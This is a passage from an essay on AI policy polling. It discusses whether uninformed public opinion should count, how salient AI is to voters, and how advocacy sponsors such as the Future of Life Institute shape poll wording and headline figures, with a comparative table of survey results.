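Ministers can dismiss an unwelcome poll result on the grounds that most respondents know little about AI. Gilbert and Zandermann make a serious version of this argument, warning that misinformed attitudes can produce laws that are too strict, or oversight so lax that it causes a backlash later. They cite Germany, which decided to close its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and, they write, ended up with more fossil fuel use and higher electricity prices. Some respondents also give made-up opinions, and a government would be unwise to base a detailed law on those.

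The opposing argument is that people who bear the risks of AI have a right to a say in how it is governed, even if they know little about it. Dreksler and colleagues point out that members of the public will use AI, feel its effects and elect the politicians who govern it. A person refused a loan by software doesn't need to know how the software works to want a human to review the decision, just as a patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology to decide which side effects are unacceptable. On this view, public ignorance is a reason to explain the choices better while still taking people's opinions into account.

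Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. Experts are better placed to judge whether a safety test works, but they have no special authority on how much risk to accept for how much benefit, or on who should bear it, because those aren't technical matters. Americans seem to want a mixture. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked what policy debates about AI should focus on, respondents gave 57% of the weight to science and 42% to the public's values.

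Discounting uninformed opinion would hardly change the result on whether to regulate AI at all. Most of the AI experts in Pew's survey also feared too little regulation more than too much, and Lundgren and Tallberg found stronger support for regulation among people who answered factual questions about AI correctly. Discounting uninformed opinion might matter more for a ban on superintelligence, because the case for one depends on disputed predictions. Few people who complain about uninformed fear propose discounting uninformed optimism too, though consistency requires it.

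Pollsters can also inform people before asking them. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, had Americans assess arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that such weapons could reduce civilian deaths. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. At least a third must therefore have seen merit on both sides:

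60 + 74 − 100 = 34%

After considering the main objections, 74% favoured a treaty, so their answer is harder to dismiss as a reflex. The result doesn't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

### Worried when asked, but busy with other things

Another reason to discount the polls is that people can say they are worried about AI without giving anything up. Respondents who express concern when a pollster asks about AI might never have raised it themselves. In the 2022 UK tracker, only 2% chose data and AI as one of the most important issues facing the country. If few people vote on an issue, a politician loses little by ignoring it, and may be right to spend the time on hospitals instead.

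That figure is from before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to 2026. Lists of priorities also miss worries about AI that people describe in other terms. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. If a pollster asked someone in that position to name the country's biggest problem, they might well say "jobs" or "the economy", and the pollster would record no concern about AI.

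Local effects can also make AI an election issue even if the technology in general isn't one. Data centres featured in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres. Candidates evidently thought enough voters cared about the issue to campaign on it, though one primary doesn't show how many did.

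Asking how strongly people feel partly substitutes for asking about their priorities. Quinnipiac found that 74% thought it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, while only 38% were very concerned about human survival. The 74% figure suggests that politicians would meet little resistance if they acted. It doesn't show that voters would punish them for failing to act, which campaigners who speak of a mandate often need to show.

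### Who paid for the question

Many of the polls that campaigners cite come from organisations with a position to defend. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, campaigns for both measures. It reported that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until scientists agree it is safe, or should never be developed, and called this "a strong consensus". Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

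The survey behind it, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), questioned 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, says it selected all of them at random and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. That margin is reliable only if the online panel was itself a probability sample.

Sponsors can influence results through what a question mentions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives the full wording of one question about a pause. The question described the pause as something "some experts have proposed" but left out other experts' reasons for opposing it. Sixty-seven percent of respondents supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure.

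Sponsors also choose which number to put first. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, leads with the 79% of voters who wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. A smaller majority, 57%, wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress. That figure better matches the headline about government rules. Such results then circulate alongside those of neutral pollsters. A memo by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) links to polls by Quinnipiac and Ipsos, but also by the AI Policy Institute and Data for Progress, which both have positions of their own.

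The best defence of the campaigners' polls is that other organisations get similar answers. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology and so might be expected to favour speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which competition with China was given as the reason to move fast.

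| Poll | Cautious option | Chose it | Chose speed or opposed the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety and data security rules, even if development slows | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | about 80% | about 20% |
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
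| Verasight | Pause the most capable AI until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | No superhuman AI until it is safe, or ever | 64% | 5% |

The two polls most closely tied to campaigns for a pause or ban, by Data for Progress and the Future of Life Institute, found less support for caution than Quinnipiac, Gallup or Fox News did. They also asked about more drastic measures, which probably explains the difference. A sponsor's interest seems to affect which policies a poll asks about and which alternatives it leaves out more than it inflates the percentages.

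Readers can't tell how many questions a sponsor left unpublished because the answers didn't help its case. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reduced this problem in June 2026 by testing several versions of its questions and publishing the full results. Sponsors also disagree with one another, even when they all want tighter control of AI. The AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer safeguards to a ban is inconvenient for the Future of Life Institute and for Sanders.
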